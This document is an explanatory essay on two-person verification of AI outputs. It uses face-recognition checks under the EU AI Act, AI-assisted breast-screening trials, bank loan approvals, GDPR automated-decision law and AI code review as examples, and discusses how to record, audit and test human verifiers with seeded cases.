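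During a live alert, two people at separate screens can still answer independently within seconds, but neither will examine the pictures as a specialist would. The officer should therefore approach the person to ask questions, not to make an arrest, and should treat what the person says and carries as new information. If the person produces a passport in another name, the two earlier confirmations of the match are not a reason to disbelieve it.

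A force with only one trained person on duty, and a legal exemption that lets that person act alone, can still improve on a single judgement. *Two out of three ain't bad* found that combining several decisions by the same person about the same faces also improves accuracy. The verifier could judge the pair, look at something else, and then judge it again without seeing the earlier answer. This won't help if a resemblance fools the verifier every time.

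## Whether an AI system can be one of the two

Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, a police force with only one trained officer on duty cannot count its face recognition software as the second verifier, because both verifiers must be natural persons. Where national law lifts the two-person requirement, one officer may act alone, but the software still does not count as a second verifier.

Counting the software's approval would add nothing anyway if it were judging its own proposals. In the earlier example, it proposed 1,000 matches, 100 of them wrong. If each proposal counted as one approval and a single verifier supplied the other, 20 wrong matches would pass, the same number as when that verifier works alone, but the log would record two approvals for each match that passed, although only one check had been made.

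A machine is more useful as a second checker if it did not make the proposal. Phillips and colleagues tested this kind of pairing on photographs that the researchers had picked, and found that one facial examiner and the best algorithm were more accurate together than two examiners. Other fields already let a machine do part of the second person's job, and the best tests of this are in breast screening.

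### One radiologist and a risk score

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each woman's X-rays. The second is there mainly to spot cancers the first missed, whereas the second verifier of a face match is there to stop false matches. The most relevant screening figure for face matches is therefore the number of healthy women called back for tests.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read the images, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, a program called Transpara rated each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

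About 7% of the examinations scored 10, so the AI removed the second reader for roughly 92% of the women. It decided who got a second radiologist but had no vote on whether to call a woman back.

The remaining radiologist saw the AI's risk score in her list of cases and again on the screen. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but she had to look at the images without the marks first. Radiologists were instructed to call back women whose examinations scored in the highest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of these women, so they were hardly deferring to the program.

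*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added those found between screenings, which screening may have missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
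| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, found more cancers and called back almost the same number of healthy women. The difference in the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that AI would not raise that rate by more than 20%, and the data are compatible with a rise of up to 18%, so it narrowly met this aim.

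Removing a reader helped, possibly because radiologists saw the cancer scores. According to Hernström and colleagues, the researchers showed them the scores to introduce a "beneficial bias", making them more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. Howard's volunteers also shifted towards the label they saw, and accepted more false matches as a result. But the cancer score told radiologists something they could not know before looking. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, so a radiologist is right to be more suspicious of images with that score.

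A similarity score gives a face verifier less information than a screening score gives a radiologist, because the software has already used the similarity score to choose the matches the verifier sees. Live face recognition also lacks a safeguard used in screening, where a radiologist read every woman's images, however low the score. Nobody checks the faces that don't raise an alert.

The trial tested the scores, the marks and the sorting together, so it can't show which of them caused the results. It also used one make of X-ray machine, one AI product and 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced. The medical journal AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, who led the 2026 analysis, as saying the results potentially justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists. She did not present them as a case for doing without radiologists, since at least one had read every examination.

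### An alert after the radiologist has answered

In the German PRAIM study, AI did not replace either of the two radiologists who independently read each examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. If either radiologist found an examination suspicious, the two met with a head radiologist to decide whether to call the woman back. Each radiologist could choose, case by case, to use a viewer with AI support. In the AI group, only one radiologist used it for about 153,000 women, and both used it for about 108,000.

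The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, and the radiologist saw the tag before reading. For the most suspicious ones, it gave no signal until the radiologist had judged the images normal. It then raised an alert, showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the other group, and slightly fewer women called back. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. (The other radiologist might have caught some of these anyway.)

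The alert appears only after the radiologist has committed to an answer, so it can't make the first look less careful. The normal tag appears before that, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce false alarms through automation bias. Radiologists nevertheless found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

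The reported 56.7% cut in workload is hypothetical because it assumes that nobody reads the tagged examinations. In that case, those 20 cancers would have gone unnoticed at screening. PRAIM was also not randomised. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for the tagged cases and switched to their old software for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this, but the corrected result is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

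The Swedish breast cancer screening study ScreenTrustCAD came closest to using AI as one of the two readers. Its radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading the mammograms, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range of 1.00 to 1.09. But an AI warning led only to a meeting where two radiologists decided whether to call the woman back.

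A deployer of face recognition could copy the German alert by adding a second system from a different supplier. Its rating would stay hidden unless a verifier confirmed a match that the system had rated as doubtful, and it would then prompt the verifier to look again. Two people would still verify the match. The screening results make this worth trying, but they don't establish that it would work on faces.

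### What people miss after a robot has checked

Radiologists in these studies corrected the AI fairly often. Students did less well in *Lean back or lean in?*, by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, when they checked circuit boards after a robot. On average, they found 3.3 of the five defects the robot missed, while students working alone found 4.2. The robot had marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the 320 pictures, so the students had seen no reason to doubt it.

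The students paired with the robot did not look any less. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, spent about 19 seconds on each at the start and 11 by the end, and rated their own effort as high. A supervisor who only timed them would not have noticed a problem. The researchers suspect that the students paired with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards without taking in what they saw. They compare this to pilots who scan a cockpit display and don't notice that it shows the wrong mode.

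The evidence is fairly thin. The experiment had 42 students, and the reported significance (p = 0.029) fits a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The robot only moved from board to board with a webcam while the researchers supplied the marks. No group worked with a human partner, so the experiment can't show whether people relax more when working with a robot than with a colleague.

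Even so, the robot was useful. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who kept those marks and found 3.3 more would have ended with about 98% of the defects, while people working alone found about 80%. Machine help can raise the total found while making people worse at catching the machine's own mistakes, and those mistakes matter most under a two-person rule for face matches.

### Separate information or a shared mistake

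A second checker helps most when it makes mistakes on different cases from the first, which requires different information, a different method or both. For example, a shopping centre's software might wrongly match a visitor to a banned shoplifter, and the guard might want a machine to check again.

- Running the same software on the same picture will almost certainly give the same answer.
- Running it on another frame helps if blur or a bad angle caused the mistake. It does not help if the visitor really looks like the shoplifter.
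- Running a different program on the same picture helps if the first program has a peculiar weakness. A strong resemblance may fool both.
- Checking something other than the face, such as whether the shoplifter is in prison that day, can settle the matter even if the two men are nearly identical.

Suppose the second program in the third option normally catches 80% of wrong matches. The wrong matches it receives have already fooled the first program, so it might catch only 40% of them. If one human verifier wrongly confirms 20%, independently of both programs, 12 of every 100 wrong matches get past the human and the second program. Two careful, independent people with that same error rate would let through 4, and one person alone would let through 20. The second program therefore helps, but much less than a second person would.

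Language models, the AI systems that write text and code, have the same difficulty. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred of them. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more. The more accurate models also made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them, so choosing a second model from another company may not make it independent.

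People share errors too, and a machine is sometimes the more independent checker. The three people at Citibank shared one misunderstanding about the Revlon payment. A simple program without AI would have stopped the payment by comparing the outgoing total with the interest due.

### When a score can replace a bank's vote

Germany's rule on two votes for larger or riskier loans does not settle whether a computer model can cast one of them. European and German guidance nevertheless assumes that banks will use models to decide some loans, and sets conditions for doing so.

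The European Banking Authority, which coordinates EU banking supervision, covered automated lending decisions in its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020). A bank must set out the powers and limits of each person or automated model that decides on loans. It must understand the model's method, data, assumptions and weaknesses, and guard against bias and poor input data. It must also regularly compare the model's results with how borrowers later behaved, and have procedures for overriding the model and referring cases to more senior staff.

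Under BaFin's 2021 principles for algorithms in decision-making, employees should also be sufficiently involved in interpreting and using the results, with more involvement when the decision is critical or risky. Firms should define in advance which cases need more intensive approval. For example, a bank might let a model approve a €5,000 car loan on its own and send every loan above a chosen amount to a person.

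Under this guidance, a model can most easily replace the single vote on a small, standardised loan. Replacing the back office's vote on the bakery's €2 million loan is much harder to justify. The analyst has to judge whether the adviser's reasoning makes sense, and a score calculated from the adviser's own figures can't replace that judgement. If the adviser has entered an optimistic sales forecast, the model will start from the same forecast. Brown and colleagues found that loan officers inflate ratings when somebody else must approve them.

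A score can do better at choosing which loans a second person should see. The bank in Berg's study used one to send only the riskier-looking applications to a risk manager. MASAI took the same approach with radiologists. Both reserved the second person's limited time for the cases where it was most useful.

The AI Act treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so their providers must make human oversight possible. But the Act's two-person rule does not apply to loans.

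### When a human signature is not enough

EU data protection law applies a different test, which is whether any person really took part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan can count as such a decision. A bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the bank relies on contract or consent, the customer can demand that a person intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The right belongs to individuals, so the bakery's company cannot invoke it, but a baker who borrows in her own name can.

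In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which one organisation calculated a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a lender a poor score for a woman who was then refused a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it had used and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, and argued that it only supplied information while the lender made the decision.

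The court ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's step had counted as the decision, the applicant would have struggled to get an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated scores.

The judgment does not specify how much reliance is too much. Earlier guidelines from the European data protection authorities partly fill this gap by requiring more than token involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. A clerk who refuses every applicant below a certain score without looking further doesn't meet that standard, and adding a second clerk who does the same doesn't change that.

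The same reasoning might apply to face recognition. Suppose two guards at a football club confirm every face match within a second. A court could find that the club had effectively left the decision to the software, even though the log lists two people. The club would then need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, because the GDPR is stricter about automated decisions that use biometric data. Applying a judgment about credit scores here would stretch it quite far, and being refused entry to a game may not be a serious enough effect for the rule to apply. Police fall under a separate directive with a similar limit.

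From 20 November 2026, the EU's new consumer credit directive also entitles a borrower to human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness. The borrower can ask for an explanation and a review, even if a person took part in the original assessment.

### Code that AI writes and AI reviews

Programmers have their own two-person rule. A developer proposes changes to a program in a pull request, and a colleague reviews them before they become part of the program. AI tools now write much of the code and can also review it.

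Some recent rules require a human signature. By 2026 the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had a rule that AI coding assistants may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. A person has to review the code, add the line and take responsibility for it. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, launched a coding agent in 2025 with a related limit. The developer who asks the agent for a change cannot approve it, because then only one person would have been involved.

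The effects of having no firm rule are clearer at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

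The company's output of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

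The amount of careful human review seems to have been fixed, and the extra work was handled by machines or approved without comment. In a given month, an author's AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as their other changes, so reviewers were cutting back on both. Late in the study, the company also began allowing some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

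He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same body of code than a new feature. These results are mildly reassuring, but the measures miss security holes, outages and code that nobody understands a year later. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose for themselves when to start using it.

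Open-source projects show a milder version of this. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations, counting a review only if it came from a person other than the author. The review rate for code without traces of AI stayed at about 80%. The rate for AI-written code was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among people the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

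A recorded human review may also be less independent than it looks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study in which people reviewing AI-written code were often steering the agent that wrote it, which makes them closer to co-authors than independent reviewers. If a similar model does the remaining review, it may accept the code's mistakes for the same reasons the first model made them.

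He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without a human review, and to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. At the company they studied, an AI system had become the second reviewer largely because there was too much work for people to do.

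## Recording, testing and auditing the checks

He et al. could detect a decline in code review because the company's records included every comment a reviewer made. A deployer of face recognition may have much less evidence, because the log that the AI Act requires must identify the people who verified a match but need not contain their answers. An entry might read "Novak, Silva, 14:02".

That entry would look the same whether Silva and Novak each made a careful comparison, Silva glanced at Novak's answer and agreed, or both pressed "confirm" without looking. Two names show at most that two people were present. To find out whether anyone looked, an auditor needs a fuller record and some matches whose correct answer the auditor already knows.

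### What to record for each verifier

For every match, a useful record holds the following about each verifier:

- the answer, on a scale from "certainly different people" to "certainly the same person", along with any later change
- the time the match appeared on the screen and the time of the answer
- what else was on the screen, such as a score, a name or the other verifier's answer
- who answered first, and from which account and device
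- the reason for a rejection, such as a different ear or a picture too blurred to judge

What the screen shows affects verifiers' answers. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people who saw only the software's verdict leaned more towards "match" than people who saw its similarity score, though the two groups were equally accurate. If a software update changes the display, an auditor who doesn't know this may blame the verifiers for a jump in confirmations.

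Recorded reasons for rejection distinguish "this is another man" from "I can't tell". Many "I can't tell" answers suggest that the camera needs moving. But if only rejections require a reason, confirming becomes easier than rejecting. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in 2026. Under the checklist, an organisation records and analyses every case in which a person overrides the system. Analysing overrides is sensible, but it can make people nervous about overriding the system.

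From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted job seekers into three groups. Advisers could overrule it, but according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. A deployer can reduce this problem by asking for a one-click reason for confirmations as well as overrides, and by auditing both.

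### Signs that nobody is looking

In the example of 1,000 proposed matches, of which 100 are wrong, a careful verifier confirms 830 and a perfect one would confirm 900. A verifier who confirms 950 must have accepted at least 50 wrong matches.

The deployer can draw that conclusion only if it knows roughly how often the software is wrong. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have accepted the recommendations without thinking, or VioGén may have been right about 95% of the time. To tell the difference for face matches, a deployer could ask trained examiners to judge a random sample of alerts.

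Nobody can properly compare two strangers' faces in one second, so a long run of one-second answers is strong evidence that the reviewer is not checking properly. Slow answers are only weak evidence of careful checking, as shown by a study in which students checked circuit boards after a robot.

The most informative figure is probably how often the two verifiers disagree before either has seen the other's answer. In the example, two careful verifiers with independent errors disagree on 194 of the 1,000 matches.

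| The pair | Disagreements in 1,000 matches | Wrong matches both confirm, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful people, independent errors | 194 | 4 |
| Two careful people, correlation of 0.5 | 97 | 12 |
| Two experts who each get 2% wrong, independent errors | 39 | almost none |
| One careful person and one who always copies | 0 | 20 |
| Two people who confirm everything | 0 | 100 |

A deployer can notice a problem with far fewer than 1,000 matches. Two independent verifiers with the example's error rates would have had about one chance in 1,000 of agreeing on all 33 alerts from the first week in Western Australia.

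A rate near zero does not prove copying, because the verifiers may be much better than those in the example or the software may propose mostly easy cases. A very high rate can also have several causes, including bad pictures and an untrained verifier. The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly should not be used until it is fixed.

### Planting matches with known answers

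A seeded test case is a case with a known answer, placed among real ones to measure whether verifiers examine the cases they are given. To make a wrong match, a shopping centre that uses facial recognition could photograph a volunteer with its own camera and have the software find the most similar stranger in a large set of photographs. To make a right match, it could pair the new picture with an old one of the same volunteer. It needs both kinds, because a verifier tested only on wrong matches could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

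Seeds help to explain a disagreement rate near zero if they are as hard as the software's typical mistakes and each verifier judges them without seeing a colleague's answer. Experts will reject nearly all the wrong seeds, and people who confirm everything will accept them all. If the verifiers miss a fifth of the wrong seeds but never disagree about real matches, either the real matches are easier or somebody is copying. Where the second verifier can see the first one's answer, the deployer can test for copying directly by showing the second verifier a wrong match that is marked as already confirmed.

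Testing a verifier with 30 wrong matches can reveal carelessness, but it can't establish that the verifier's rate of wrongful confirmations is very low. Someone who wrongly confirms 20% of wrong matches has about one chance in 800 of rejecting all 30, but someone who wrongly confirms 9.5% will reject them all 5% of the time. So even after a perfect score, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 rejections without a mistake.

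Finding out whether two verifiers miss the same wrong seeds also takes more than 30 of them. Out of 30, two careful people would both miss about 1 if their errors were independent and about 4 if the correlation were 0.5, and chance could easily hide that difference.

A site that handles 33 real alerts a week and plants one wrong match for every eleven of them gets three test results a week, so a verifier who sees every planted match needs ten weeks to reach 30 results. A small site may do better to test its verifiers in one sitting, though people tend to take more care when they know they are being tested.

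### How realistic the seeds must be

Many countries require airports to plant test cases. A system called threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Under EU rules, at many airports a screener who scores too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

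The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Most of these came from trays of loose items, where the figure was 65%, compared with 8% for images placed inside a bag.

Unrealistic seeds inflate detection scores. If a screener recognises a third of the seeds as fakes and catches half of the rest, she scores 67% while catching only half of the realistic threats. A guard might similarly recognise a seeded face because the lighting doesn't match the time of day, or because the same volunteer appears every Tuesday. The deployer should use its own cameras, replace its volunteers often, and let the software choose the lookalikes, since people tend to pick easier ones.

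The system has to reveal that a case was a seed as soon as both verifiers have answered, before anyone radios a steward. It should not show seeds during a busy live alert, because a test could delay the check on a real person. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only where this doesn't harm operators' performance or affect individuals.

### When wrong matches are rare

People often miss things they rarely come across. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers detect a smaller share of threats when 2% of bags contain one than when 50% do, because they look at fewer objects in each image. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when a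 tenth were. Other researchers have found the effect in professionals too.

A verifier's error rate may therefore rise as the software improves, and a second verifier may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in search tasks, including having two people search together. When one searcher in a pair missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also caused more false alarms. Later studies of paired searchers have given mixed results.

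Seeds might help by making errors less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for letters that seldom appeared. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the targets without seeds and 75.6% of the real targets when the researchers mixed in seeds with feedback. Their eye movements showed that they looked first at items that resembled the seeded letter, but didn't look at more of the screen. In another, students searched for two kinds of letter while the seeds contained only one, and they got no better at finding the other. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from encountering targets more often, not from the feedback alone.

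If this carries over to faces, a deployer should vary the lookalikes it seeds. Guards who see only lookalikes of young men may not get better at judging older women. But the finding may not carry over, because finding a letter is a more clear-cut task than judging a likeness.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested seeds on a task where people are unsure: finding simulated tumours, which appeared in 4% of images. In one protocol, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved to read seeds, which raised the share of images with a tumour to 44%. With realistic tumours, the readers who saw seeds probably found more of them, but they raised almost three times as many false alarms. They had become more willing to report a tumour but no better at telling tumours from background.

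For face matches, this suggests that many wrong seeds would make verifiers reject more matches, both wrong and right. A deployer that only wants to measure its verifiers should keep the usual proportion of right and wrong matches. One that also wants to keep them alert can add more wrong seeds and watch for a rise in wrongful rejections. In Western Australia, three extra wrong seeds a week would have raised the share of wrong alerts from 6% to 14%.

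Verifiers' beliefs about the software may also matter. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 94 people the same face matching advice, which was about 93% accurate, but described its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. Wrong advice did the most damage when people believed the 95% figure. A verifier who regularly sees seeded cases has reason to be wary of such a figure.

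### Who sees the results

Verifiers should see their own results soon after each seeded test case, and a supervisor should see each verifier's results by name, since individual feedback stopped people loafing in Cymek's experiments. Verifiers can't be relied on to notice their own decline. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people had only weak insight into how well they matched faces.

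A manager whose bonus depends on catching shoplifters is a poor choice to hold the scores, because he may pressure whoever rejects the most matches. Low scores should lead to training first, as at airports. If they lead straight to dismissal, colleagues will soon warn each other which faces are fake. Sending the provider the results without names would be useful, since they show which of the software's mistakes people miss.

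### Checklists and tests

An outside auditor can inspect the arrangements or test whether they work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares these approaches for the AI Act. A checklist takes little effort, but an auditor can tick "staff know about automation bias" without learning whether they resist it. In a test, staff oversee the system for a set period while researchers record which of its errors they catch. The test requires people trained in running experiments, its results may not hold at another site, and nobody has established how often to repeat it.

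Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where its results are unclear. They warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always defend its choice afterwards as the best possible. Seeded cases are a cheaper test, because a deployer can use its own staff and cameras. Setting the pass mark in advance stops the deployer from adjusting it to fit the result.

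The EDPS checklist is a self-assessment, and the EDPS states that it isn't a formal test of compliance. It covers planting anomalies, recording how often operators disagree, and auditing a fixed share of the logs, such as 10%.

Auditing a 10% sample will find few errors on its own. In the example, two careful, independent verifiers confirm 733 matches, 4 of them wrong, and a random tenth of the 733 has only about a one in three chance of including a wrong one. The resemblance that fooled the verifiers may also fool the auditor. It is better to record what happened after each confirmation, because when a steward approaches the person, their passport often shows within minutes whether the match was right. People whose matches the verifiers rejected walk on unchecked, so the most practical way to measure wrongful rejections is to seed the verifiers' work with matches known to be right.

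### When the two disagree

The EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker for disagreements, with referral to senior management where necessary. In the example, adding a third person to break ties raises the number of right matches that pass from 729 to about 875 and the number of wrong matches that pass from 4 to about 10, or about 23 extra right matches for each extra wrong one.

Letting a single "no" reject a match is better only if confirming a wrong match does more than 23 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true if armed officers will arrest the person, but it is very unlikely if a steward will only ask them a question.

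These figures overstate how well the tie-breaker works, because matches that two people disagree on are probably harder than average. If the third person confirms half of the disputed wrong matches instead of a fifth, 20 wrong matches pass in all, the same as with one verifier alone.

Knowing that a match is in dispute may also sway the tie-breaker. In the example, 84% of disputed matches are right, so a tie-breaker who knew this and always said yes would usually be correct but would let through 36 wrong matches. In the Australian screening programme that Chen and Howe describe, the third radiologist sees only disputed images. A deployer can hide which matches are disputed by mixing in some on which the first two checkers agreed.

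### Asking until someone says yes

A manager who wants a suspect stopped may respond to a "no" by asking somebody else, and then somebody else again. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of wrong matches, independently of the others, the chance of collecting two confirmations for a wrong match grows quickly:

| People asked | Wrong matches with at least two confirmations, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
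| 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 62 |

With five people, the procedure is already worse than one verifier working alone, who lets through 20.

Article 14(5) of the AI Act probably doesn't forbid this directly. It requires two confirmations and attaches no consequence to a refusal.

Other parts of Article 14 support the opposite view. People must be able to oversee the system effectively, and oversight must aim to minimise risks even under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It is easy to foresee a manager asking different people until one gives the second signature, so a provider has good reason to make the software close a match after a refusal. A regulator could fairly argue that oversight isn't effective if a refusal changes nothing, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

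The log offers some protection in the meantime. It has to identify the people involved in verifying the result, and someone who checked a match and rejected it was surely involved. If three people rejected a match before two confirmed it, a log that names only the two is arguably incomplete.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of verifiers before anyone answers. After a final "no", the deployer should reopen the match only if it has new evidence, such as a clearer picture.

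### Workload, partners and rank

In the example, two parallel checks require each person to make 1,000 comparisons. This would take five hours of continuous looking at 18 seconds per comparison, the time White's passport staff had for each list.

EU rules let airport screeners review images for only 20 minutes at a time, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which busy screeners began to catch fewer seeded threats after ten minutes. The first drop was only 2%, but the decline sped up as the shift went on. If face verifiers followed the 20-minute rule, each would need 15 sessions for the 1,000 matches.

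The EDPS recommends capping reviewers' workload for each shift and giving them no other tasks during oversight. Minimum workloads can lead to careless reviews. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, automatically compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but according to the EDPS many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

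The EDPS recommends rotating operators between tasks so that they don't get used to one. Changing partners should also make it harder for two people to get into the habit of approving each other's answers without checking them, though there is little evidence for this. Changing partners does help the auditor. If Novak and Silva always work together and never disagree, the auditor can't tell which of them is copying. If four verifiers rotate through all six possible pairs, and disagreements vanish only when Silva is on duty, it is fairly clear that Silva is copying.

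Rank is harder to manage, and its effect on pairs of face verifiers seems largely unmeasured. A junior guard may hesitate to reject what the head of security has confirmed. In a study cited by the EDPS, researchers from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests.

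It helps if verifiers answer without seeing each other's answers, because the junior guard then answers before she knows what her boss thinks. If verifiers may change their answers after comparing reasons, the record will show who gives way. When the junior guard makes 36 out of 40 changes, the two are probably agreeing because of rank. The tie-breaker should not be either verifier's boss, so there is reason to be cautious about referring disputes to senior management.

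### When both verifiers were wrong

The AI Act places its duties on the provider and the deployer, so a regulator investigating a wrongful confirmation would look to them before the two people who made it. IAPP notes that it will still matter whether those two people followed the system's instructions.

The EDPS argues that an error should lead to an investigation of the tools, the workload and the procedures, and that operators should not be made scapegoats. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television programme on her phone. American investigators blamed her distraction, but they also found that Uber's system had not done enough to make sure she was watching the road.

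A deployer can follow this advice and still hold each verifier responsible for checking properly. It should judge each verifier on their own check rather than divide the blame for the outcome. Two guards who spent a minute comparing two nearly identical men and got it wrong did their job, and the deployer should find out why the software and the procedure gave them only two faces to compare. If the record instead shows that both guards confirmed the match within a second, they bear some responsibility, and so does a manager who gave them 400 matches to check that morning.

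Whether the person wrongly stopped can also sue the verifiers personally depends on national law, and police officers may face misconduct proceedings as well.
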